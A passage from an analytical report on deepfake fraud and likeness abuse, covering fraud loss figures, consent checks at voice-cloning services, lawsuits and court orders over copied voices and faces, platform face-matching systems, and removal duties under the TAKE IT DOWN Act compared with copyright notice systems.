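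The available loss figures are large but provide little information about deepfakes in particular. The Canadian figures come from the Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre's *Fraud Prevention Month 2026* (2026) and *Fraud Trends* (2026), and from CP24's *Canadians have already lost $103 million to crypto investment scams this year* (2025). The American figures are from the FBI, as quoted in SmarterArticles' *Your Face Is Not Yours* (2026).

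| What the figure covers | Period | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|
| All fraud, Canada | 2025 | C$704 million |
| Investment fraud, Canada | 2025 | C$351 million |
| Cryptocurrency investment fraud, Canada | January to mid-July 2025 | C$103 million |
| All fraud, Canada | First half of 2026 | C$351 million |
| Complaints involving AI, United States | 2025 | US$893 million |

The two figures of C$351 million match by coincidence. Canadian losses in the first half of 2026 ran at about the same rate as in 2025. The 3,867 victims of investment fraud in 2025 lost an average of about C$91,000, so Friesen's loss was fairly typical. Skene lost about ten times that much.

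The Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre estimates that only 5% to 10% of fraud is reported. If unreported frauds were as large on average as reported ones, Canadians would have lost between C$3.5 billion and C$7 billion in six months. The real total is probably lower, since people are more likely to report a big loss.

The Canadian categories don't separate out frauds that used a deepfake. The FBI counted AI-related complaints for the first time in 2025 and found 22,364. Investment fraud accounted for about $632 million of the $893 million lost. The FBI treats these figures as a minimum, and victims can only report AI that they noticed.

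The Canadian totals also don't show how often anyone identified or charged a fraudster, or how often victims got money back. CTV's reports on Skene and Friesen mention no arrest or repayment. A friend set up an online fundraiser to help Skene with her living costs.

A legal right over one's likeness would do little for Skene or Friesen. SmarterArticles points out that Carney, whose face the criminals used, has an established claim under Canadian law for the commercial use of his identity. The women can sue for fraud, but they would have to find the people who defrauded them.

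In August 2026 Stephen Crawford, an Ontario minister, asked the federal government for "an all-out ban on AI deepfakes and impersonations", with steep fines and jail time. Fraud is already a crime, so a ban would mostly add another charge against people the police can't find. It would also cover satirists, film studios and anyone else making harmless replicas.

Phone calls in a relative's voice leave even less evidence than adverts. Gary Schildhorn, a Philadelphia lawyer, told a Senate panel in 2023 that he nearly wired money after a tearful call from someone who sounded like his son. The caller said he was in jail after a car accident that hurt a pregnant woman. Schildhorn's real son rang him before he sent the money, according to Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025).

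### Whether voice services check for consent

Anyone who wants a cloned voice can use a commercial service, though a consent check might stop them. In March 2025 the American non-profit Consumer Reports published *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, which describes its test of six such services. Its staff tried to clone a colleague's voice from existing audio. IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) reports what each service required.

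| Service | What the user had to do |
|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT, Lovo | Tick a box, or make a similar declaration, that they had the right to clone the voice |
| Descript | Read out and record a consent statement, which Consumer Reports found easy to bypass |
| Resemble AI | Pass a somewhat stronger check, which could also fail |

A ticked consent box gives a company evidence to cite in court, but it doesn't stop anyone willing to lie. Consumer Reports wanted every service to watermark its output and require a recorded consent statement unique to each request. A unique statement is harder to fake than a fixed one because a fraudster can't reuse an old recording. But the fraudster could clone the voice on a service that only requires a ticked box, then use the clone to record the statement for the stricter service. The stricter service's protection therefore depends partly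 on the checks other services use.

The test is 21 months old, and the companies may have tightened their checks since then. The published results also don't include how many people each service turns away, which matters more than the wording of its form.

Open-weight voice models have no such check. Microsoft released one, VibeVoice, in August 2025 and took down its speech-generating code within weeks, saying people had used the model in ways the company hadn't intended. Others had already copied the code. Resemble AI's open model, Chatterbox, adds an inaudible watermark to every recording it generates, but users can delete that step.

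Commercial services may still make the most convincing voices. In a 2026 study described by SmarterArticles, Nicolas Müller and Wei Herng Choong asked 1,768 people to judge recordings from 138 speech systems. Listeners correctly identified 71.2% of the synthetic recordings, slightly below the 72.9% in a similar 2021 study, but only 61.3% of those from commercial services. Fraudsters who want the best clones still have a reason to use companies that could check for consent and keep records. But the study's participants were listening for fakes, and a frightened parent on a bad phone line would probably accept a much worse imitation.

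Downloading a model also doesn't hide everything a fraudster does. Whoever made the Carney videos, for example, would still have needed to place adverts. But investigators lose the account at the voice company, which may be the only lead when the caller uses a disposable phone.

### Suits over copied voices and faces

People whose voice or face was copied have sued under several laws. *Is This Real?*, a 2026 guide by the law firm Wiley, lists the right of publicity first.

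*Lehrman v. Lovo* is the leading American case over a cloned voice. Voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage say that clients on the freelance site Fiverr hired them to record scripts and assured them the recordings would have only limited uses, such as academic research. Lehrman later heard a voice like his own on a podcast. The couple traced it to Lovo, one of the four companies that asked Consumer Reports only for a declaration, and sued in federal court in New York in May 2024.

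In July 2025 the judge dismissed the actors' trademark claims and most of their copyright claims, but let them continue with claims for breach of contract and under New York's likeness and consumer protection laws. The ruling did not decide whether Lovo had broken the law, but it shows that working actors who aren't famous can get past the first stage of a lawsuit without a federal likeness law.

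In January 2024, the estate of the comedian George Carlin sued the makers of the podcast *Dudesy* over an hour-long special that imitated his voice, relying on copyright and California's publicity law. The makers had released the special under their own names, so the estate didn't have to identify them. The two sides settled by April, and the makers agreed to remove the special.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which has applied since July 2024, was supposed to make such cases easier for musicians. It doesn't seem to have produced a well-known judgment yet. It may still have influenced contracts and settlements, which rarely become public.

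Indian courts have gone furthest in acting against unidentified defendants. India has no specific law on digital replicas, so judges rely on personality rights, which they have developed partly from the constitutional right to privacy. In September 2023 the actor Anil Kapoor obtained a Delhi High Court order against defendants who included unknown persons, or "John Does". It temporarily barred them from exploiting his name, image and voice for profit, including through AI. The court also told domain registrars to suspend certain web addresses and the authorities to block links. In July 2024 the Bombay High Court made a similar order for the singer Arijit Singh against defendants that included services offering AI versions of his voice. Other film stars and singers have since obtained similar orders.

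An order like Kapoor's works because registrars and platforms can obey it even if the uploader never learns that it exists. It suits a film star who mainly wants clips and fake merchandise taken down. But it can't get compensation from someone nobody has found, and Kapoor's lawyers may have to keep adding new links. These orders are also mostly interim and made after hearing only one side, so a satirist covered by one might have to hire a lawyer to argue that the clip was lawful. Skene could hardly have used this route, since her money was gone by the time she knew the advert was fake.

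### Who settles, who refuses and who is never found

| Defendant | Legal basis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Known firms** | | |
| Lingo Telecom | FCC rules on verifying caller ID | Agreed to pay $1 million |
| Two calling firms in the Biden case | Voting rights, phone and state election laws | Accepted a consent judgment |
| Lovo | Contract, New York likeness and consumer laws | Judge let the claims continue in July 2025 |
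| **Known people** | | |
| Kramer, fined by the FCC | Truth in Caller ID Act | $6 million, which he refuses to pay |
| Kramer, prosecuted by New Hampshire | Voter suppression and impersonating a candidate | Acquitted |
| Kramer, sued by three voters | Voting rights, phone and state election laws | $22,500, which he refuses to pay |
| Makers of the Carlin special | Copyright and publicity law | Settled and removed the special |
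| **Nobody identifiable** | | |
| Fraudsters behind the Carney adverts | Fraud | No arrest or repayment reported |
| Unnamed users of Anil Kapoor's likeness | Personality rights | Temporary ban, with links and web addresses blocked |

The firms in the table had reasons to cooperate that Kramer lacked. A phone company needs the FCC's goodwill to stay in business, while Kramer could tell reporters that he wouldn't pay. The Carlin case suggests that people with an audience and a reputation also tend to settle.

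The table covers only cases that reached the news, and journalists tend to notice the ones with a court ruling or a famous victim, so it probably makes enforcement look more successful than it is.

### How much of the money comes back

For fraud, the most useful figure would be the share of stolen money that victims recover:

The share of losses recovered equals the share reported, multiplied by the share of reported losses where somebody traces the money or the offender, multiplied by the share of those traced losses that is returned.

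If victims report 10% of losses, investigators trace 10% of the reported money, and victims get back half of the traced money, they recover only 0.5% of what they lost. The 10% reporting rate is the upper end of the Canadian estimate, and the other two numbers are invented because nobody seems to publish them for deepfake fraud.

A fraud centre could follow 1,000 reports of impersonation fraud for two years and record whether anyone identified an offender, whether prosecutors brought charges, and how much money the victim got back from the offender, a bank or a platform. Canada alone had almost 4,000 investment fraud victims in 2025. If 20 of the 1,000 victims recovered something, the true rate would be between about 1% and 3%. Comparing them with a second group, who lost similar sums to frauds without a cloned face or voice, would show whether AI makes offenders harder to catch. If offenders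 are just as hard to catch without it, the problem is cross-border fraud, and rules about synthetic media would barely affect it.

The same study could help show what open-weight voice models have changed. Researchers would save the recordings used in the frauds and ask the main voice companies to check them against their own watermarks and logs. A match would prove that a commercial service had made the voice and a consent check could have stopped it. Recordings without a match might come from a downloaded model or from a company that kept poor records, so researchers would have to report their source as unknown.

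The consent checks are easier to test. Every six months, researchers could try to clone volunteers' voices on the 30 most-used services without completing the required consent step. That would update the Consumer Reports test and show whether the weakest services were improving.

Fake adverts would be the easiest frauds to trace this way, because platforms can keep copies of the videos. Calls like the one to Schildhorn usually couldn't be traced, since few people record a call from someone they think is their son.

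## Whether removal by platforms keeps up with volume

The advert that led to Judy Skene's losses showed one of the best-known faces in Canada. Meta now uses face recognition to look for famous people in suspected scam adverts, and YouTube looks for enrolled people in new videos. Unlike hash matching, which finds copies of pictures already reported, face matching can find new fakes of people whose faces the platform has on file.

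### How face and voice matching works

Meta starts with adverts that its systems already suspect. Its software turns each face into an embedding, a set of numbers describing the face, which Meta says it compares with embeddings made from photos of public figures. If the faces match, Meta checks whether the advert is a scam and blocks it if so. A person does some of these checks, according to Meta's *How are we using facial recognition technology to protect you from scams*.

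In *Testing New Ways to Combat Scams* (2024), Meta said it would automatically enrol public figures whose faces scammers had used, notify them and let them opt out. It deletes the facial data taken from an advert after one comparison.

On YouTube, people have to enrol themselves. The platform's help page, YouTube's main account of the system, describes four steps:

1. *Enrolment.* The person must be an adult who owns or manages a channel. They supply government ID and a short video of their face, and YouTube can take up to five days to verify them.
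2. *Comparison.* YouTube searches each new upload once for enrolled faces. To do this it has to detect everybody's face, but it discards the data on people who haven't enrolled.
3. *The person's decision.* They review the possible matches and can ask for removal, make a copyright claim or leave the video up.
4. *YouTube's decision.* Staff review removal requests and may refuse them, for example because the video is parody or satire.

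The search covers only new uploads, according to PPC Land's *YouTube's AI face shield now covers every creator 18 and over*. If the nurse with 30 fake videos enrolled today, YouTube wouldn't find those 30, and she would have to report them herself.

Some of the matches YouTube's software finds are real footage, such as a clip from the person's own channel that somebody else has reposted. Others will be mistakes, and with so many uploads there could be a lot of them. If people uploaded 10 million videos a day, each showing one face, and the software wrongly matched two strangers once in a million comparisons, every enrolled person would get ten wrong matches a day. With a million people enrolled, somebody would have to review 10 million wrong matches a day. These numbers are invented, but they show why YouTube asks the enrolled person to look first, which saves YouTube money but takes up the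 person's time.

Since August 2026, a likeness claim on YouTube has been able to block a video. *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* (Rijo, 2026) reports that uploaders can dispute a block on four grounds and that a block doesn't count as a strike, a penalty that can eventually close a channel. In September, YouTube added voice as an extra check on face matches, according to *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections* (Macdonald, 2026). On 4 December, YouTube announced on its blog that it can also detect AI imitations of singing voices (Diab, 2026), but this is too recent for any results.

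### Who has enrolled, and what happened

Meta has enrolled more than 500,000 public figures, according to Engadget's *Meta sues advertisers in Brazil and China over 'celeb bait' scams*. According to Meta results reported by Social Media Today, user reports of celebrity scam adverts fell by 22%, and in testing, face recognition more than doubled the number of these adverts that Meta detected and removed.

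Those two figures together suggest that most of the adverts still got through. If criminals kept submitting the same number, and reports rose and fell with the adverts people saw, a doubling of detection and a 22% fall in reports would mean that Meta went from catching about 18% of the adverts to about 36%, still missing 64%. This calculation is rough because one figure comes from testing and the other from use, and criminals may have changed how many adverts they submitted. Meta could easily replace it by publishing its own estimate of how many it misses. Its Oversight Board, which it set up to review its moderation, has criticised it for not doing enough about these scams.

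YouTube began developing its likeness-detection tool in 2024 with the talent agency CAA and tested it with famous creators such as MrBeast. It opened a pilot for officials, candidates and journalists in March 2026, and since May any adult creator has been able to enrol. Minors still can't, even if a classmate has made a fake of them.

YouTube gave no figures for matches or removals when Axios covered the pilot in *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026). Amjad Hanif, its vice president of creator products, said creators had flagged relatively few videos because most turned out to be "fairly benign or additive to their overall business". That is plausible for a star, who gets publicity from fans' silly clips, but it is a poor guide to what a journalist or a nurse would find. eWeek's *YouTube Expands AI Likeness Detection to Celebrities* similarly says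 that wider access isn't yet proof of protection at scale.

A small number of removals could also mean that the tool misses fakes, or that people don't bother with the form. To tell these explanations apart, somebody would have to upload known fakes of enrolled volunteers and count how many the tool finds.

### Notices under the 48-hour duty

There is little public information about the TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal duty, more than six months after it took effect. The FTC opened a website for complaints about platforms on the first day but hasn't given a count of complaints in its public guidance. The Act doesn't require platforms to publish anything.

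Platforms publish their voluntary transparency reports months after the periods they cover. Snap's *Transparency Report* (2026) came out on 30 June but covers only July to December 2025. Much of Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) also covers late 2025. If Snap keeps to its schedule, its next report will include about six weeks under the new duty, and its report on the first full half-year will appear in mid-2027.

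There is better evidence on whether victims can file a notice at all. For Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*, reporters checked 16 apps and platforms three times in the week before the deadline and found a way to report a sexual deepfake on 15 of them. The exception was Apple's App Store, which may not count as a forum for user content.

Some of the forms were hard to find or use. Bluesky required an account to report anything, and Snapchat's app had no option that mentioned deepfakes. Rachel Keels, a Cornell Tech student, found that adverts for paid removal services can push the free forms down the search results. Someone who has just discovered a fake nude of herself may well pay a company for a removal that the platform has to provide for free.

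*Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), the best test of response times, predates the law. Researchers posted 50 AI-generated nude images on X and reported 25 as copyright infringement and 25 as nonconsensual nudity. X removed all the images reported for copyright within 25 hours and none of the others in more than three weeks. Chance can't explain the gap. Even if X removed 12% of images reported as nonconsensual nudity, a sample of 25 would have no removals only about 4% of the time.

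The pictures were of the same kind and on the same platform, so X could clearly remove them quickly when it wanted to. A platform that ignores a valid copyright notice risks paying damages, but in 2024 no federal law created a similar risk for ignoring a report of nudity. *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026) presents the result as evidence that legal pressure matters, which seems right.

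Copyright doesn't help most victims. A woman may own the copyright in a selfie that somebody altered, but usually not in a photo that a friend took.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act now sets a separate penalty for platforms that fail to act on nudity reports. Repeating the X experiment would most directly test whether this has worked, but nobody appears to have published a repeat. Advocates quoted in Axios' *What's next for the nation's first AI deepfakes law* (2026) expected that companies would not comply properly until somebody took them to court.

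### What copyright notices show

Copyright holders have spent decades sending notices about millions of small infringers, many of them anonymous or abroad, and their experience is the best available guide to what happens when a removal system grows very large. TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”* and *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* provide the figures for Google and YouTube, and Microsoft's *Copyright Content Removal Requests* provides those for Bing. Content ID is YouTube's system for matching uploads against copyright holders' files.

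| System | Period | Volume | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Search | 2025 | Over 5 billion links reported | 54% removed; 35% weren't in Google's index yet; 8% were repeats; no action on 3% |
| Bing | January to June 2026 | 255 million links reported | 99.7% accepted |
| YouTube's Content ID | 2025 | 2.5 billion claims | Uploaders disputed 0.5% |
| YouTube's public form | 2025 | About 2.7 million removals | Uploaders contested 9.9% |

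Google received about 250,000 notices a year 15 years ago and now gets more than 14 million links a day. Link-Busters, a firm that works for book publishers, reported 3.2 billion of the links. No human staff could read that many, so Google presumably uses software to process them. Google also blocks reported pages that it hasn't indexed yet, so they never appear in search results.

Removal systems can handle enormous volume for copyright because copyright holders have two advantages that deepfake victims lack. They know exactly which work they own, so software can compare an upload with the original. They also have the money to hire firms to search the web all day, which a nurse looking for deepfakes of herself does not.

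Content ID also keeps pace partly because most claims don't lead to removal. In 2025, copyright holders chose to leave the videos up and take the advertising revenue on more than 90% of their claims. YouTube has considered something similar for likenesses, which might suit a celebrity whose fans make harmless clips but wouldn't help somebody who wants a fake nude removed.

Copyright notices to Google make a pirate site harder to find, but the site stays online. The three domains that copyright holders reported most to Google in 2025 all had links to Anna's Archive, a search engine for pirated books.

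### Abuse of notices

YouTube restricts Content ID to about 7,600 approved copyright holders, of whom 4,454 used it in 2025, but anybody can send requests through the public form. YouTube's reviewers thought more than 6% of those requests were probably false claims of ownership, a rate over ten times higher than for its other copyright tools. Google's *Highlights from the YouTube Copyright Transparency Report* gives about the same rate for the second half of 2023.

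AI has made bad notices easier to send. *Transparency Report Update* (2026), from Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, describes a firm called Enforcity that sent AI-generated notices about material Automattic didn't host. Staff had to process 838 of them in six months. Automattic suspects that such firms get paid per report, whatever its quality. The TAKE IT DOWN Act's provision for authorised agents will help people who can't face sending requests themselves, but it could also attract firms like Enforcity.

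Few people contest a removal. Uploaders disputed only one Content ID claim in 200, but they won 67% of those disputes, or about 8.7 million. Some won only because the claimant gave up or didn't reply in time, which doesn't prove that the claim was wrong. But the EFF says creators are afraid to dispute claims in case they lose their channel, so many wrong claims probably go uncontested. The true error rate could be well above or somewhat below what the disputes suggest, and a low dispute rate doesn't show that few claims are wrong.

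### Wrongful removals and victims who must keep reporting

The TAKE IT DOWN Act is more like YouTube's public form than Content ID because anyone can send a request. The Act has no counter-notice procedure. Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn told Indicator that she worries most about the law's effect on trans people, sex workers who post their own work, and political speech. President Trump told Congress last year that he would use the law for himself. Pfefferkorn also expects the government to go easier on platforms close to it, particularly X.

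Nobody has published a count of wrongful removals under the Act, so these remain predictions. She also thinks the duty could do a lot of good, because victims fear that anyone who looks them up will find the pictures.

Victims have a different complaint, which is that they must find and report every new fake. The number online at any time depends on how fast the maker posts them and how long each one lasts:

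fakes online = new fakes per day × average days each one stays up

Suppose a man posts five new fakes of a former girlfriend every day. She takes three days to find each one and the platform takes two more to remove it, so about 25 are online at any time. If the platform responded within an hour, there would still be about 15. If she found each one immediately and the platform still took two days, there would be ten. In this example, finding the fakes faster helps more than removing them faster, and face matching is the only tool described here that would speed up finding a new picture. But platforms use it on scam adverts and YouTube videos, not on the sites and apps where most sexual fakes circulate.

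The two complaints conflict only if platforms have to settle every request before they act. Suppose a platform gets 10,000 requests and 6% are false, as with YouTube's copyright form. Checking every request before removing anything would protect the 600 people who posted lawful pictures but make 9,400 victims wait. Hiding every reported picture at once, then restoring the lawful ones after an appeal, would help the victims, and the 600 would have their pictures hidden for a few days. The Berkman Klein Center at Harvard reports that the main platforms leave reported pictures visible while they check, and its researchers want platforms to hide them in the meantime.

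That bargain is reasonable for intimate images, where a few days' delay rarely harms the public. It is much worse for likeness claims in general. A satirical video about a candidate may be irrelevant a week later, so an appeal can't undo a wrongful block just before an election. Videos that YouTube blocks over likeness claims need a faster appeal than nude pictures do, and somebody other than the politician making the claim should decide.

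### Where notices don't reach

Many fakes circulate in private groups, often as disappearing messages. A woman shown in one may hear about it from a friend but have no link to report, and the company can't search for it if the messages are encrypted. The 48-hour removal duty nominally covers messaging apps but does little for her.

Some sites have no intention of complying with removal requests. An anonymous operator abroad can ignore them, and the FTC would have to find him before it could act. Victims can ask Google to drop the pages from its results, using a form that covers fakes, but people who already know the address can still visit the site.

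### Counting what stays online

Pfefferkorn's list in Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* is a good start on what platforms should publish: how many notices they receive and reject, how long removal takes, how many pictures they later restore, and how many different people the notices concern. Platforms should also report the share of pictures they removed within 48 hours, because an average removal time can hide long delays. A platform that removed 90% of pictures in an hour and took three weeks over the rest would have an average of just over two days. Reports should also include how many views each picture had before it came down, since removing a fake on the second day does little if it got nearly all its views on the first.

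Outsiders could check the platforms' figures by repeating the X experiment on ten platforms with fakes of consenting adult volunteers, who could truthfully sign the removal requests. The researchers would need permission from the platforms or a regulator, and accounts with almost no followers. With 100 pictures per platform, if 95 were removed in time, the true rate would probably be between about 89% and 98%. The researchers would then post cropped copies and entirely new fakes of the same volunteers, and record how many the platform caught without another request.

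Independent reviewers could measure how often platforms remove pictures by mistake by checking a random sample of 1,000 removed pictures from each large platform. If 60 of a platform's 1,000 turned out to be lawful, its true rate of mistaken removals would be between about 5% and 8%.

Neither test would show whether victims are better off. A helpline could measure that by following 300 people who report sexual fakes and, with their permission, using face matching to count the fakes of them on public sites every week for a year. If the count fell and stayed low, removal would be keeping up with the people making the fakes. If it kept returning to its starting level, removal would not be keeping up, even if platforms met every 48-hour deadline. The count would miss fakes in private groups, so the helpline should also ask each person whether anyone had mentioned seeing a new one.
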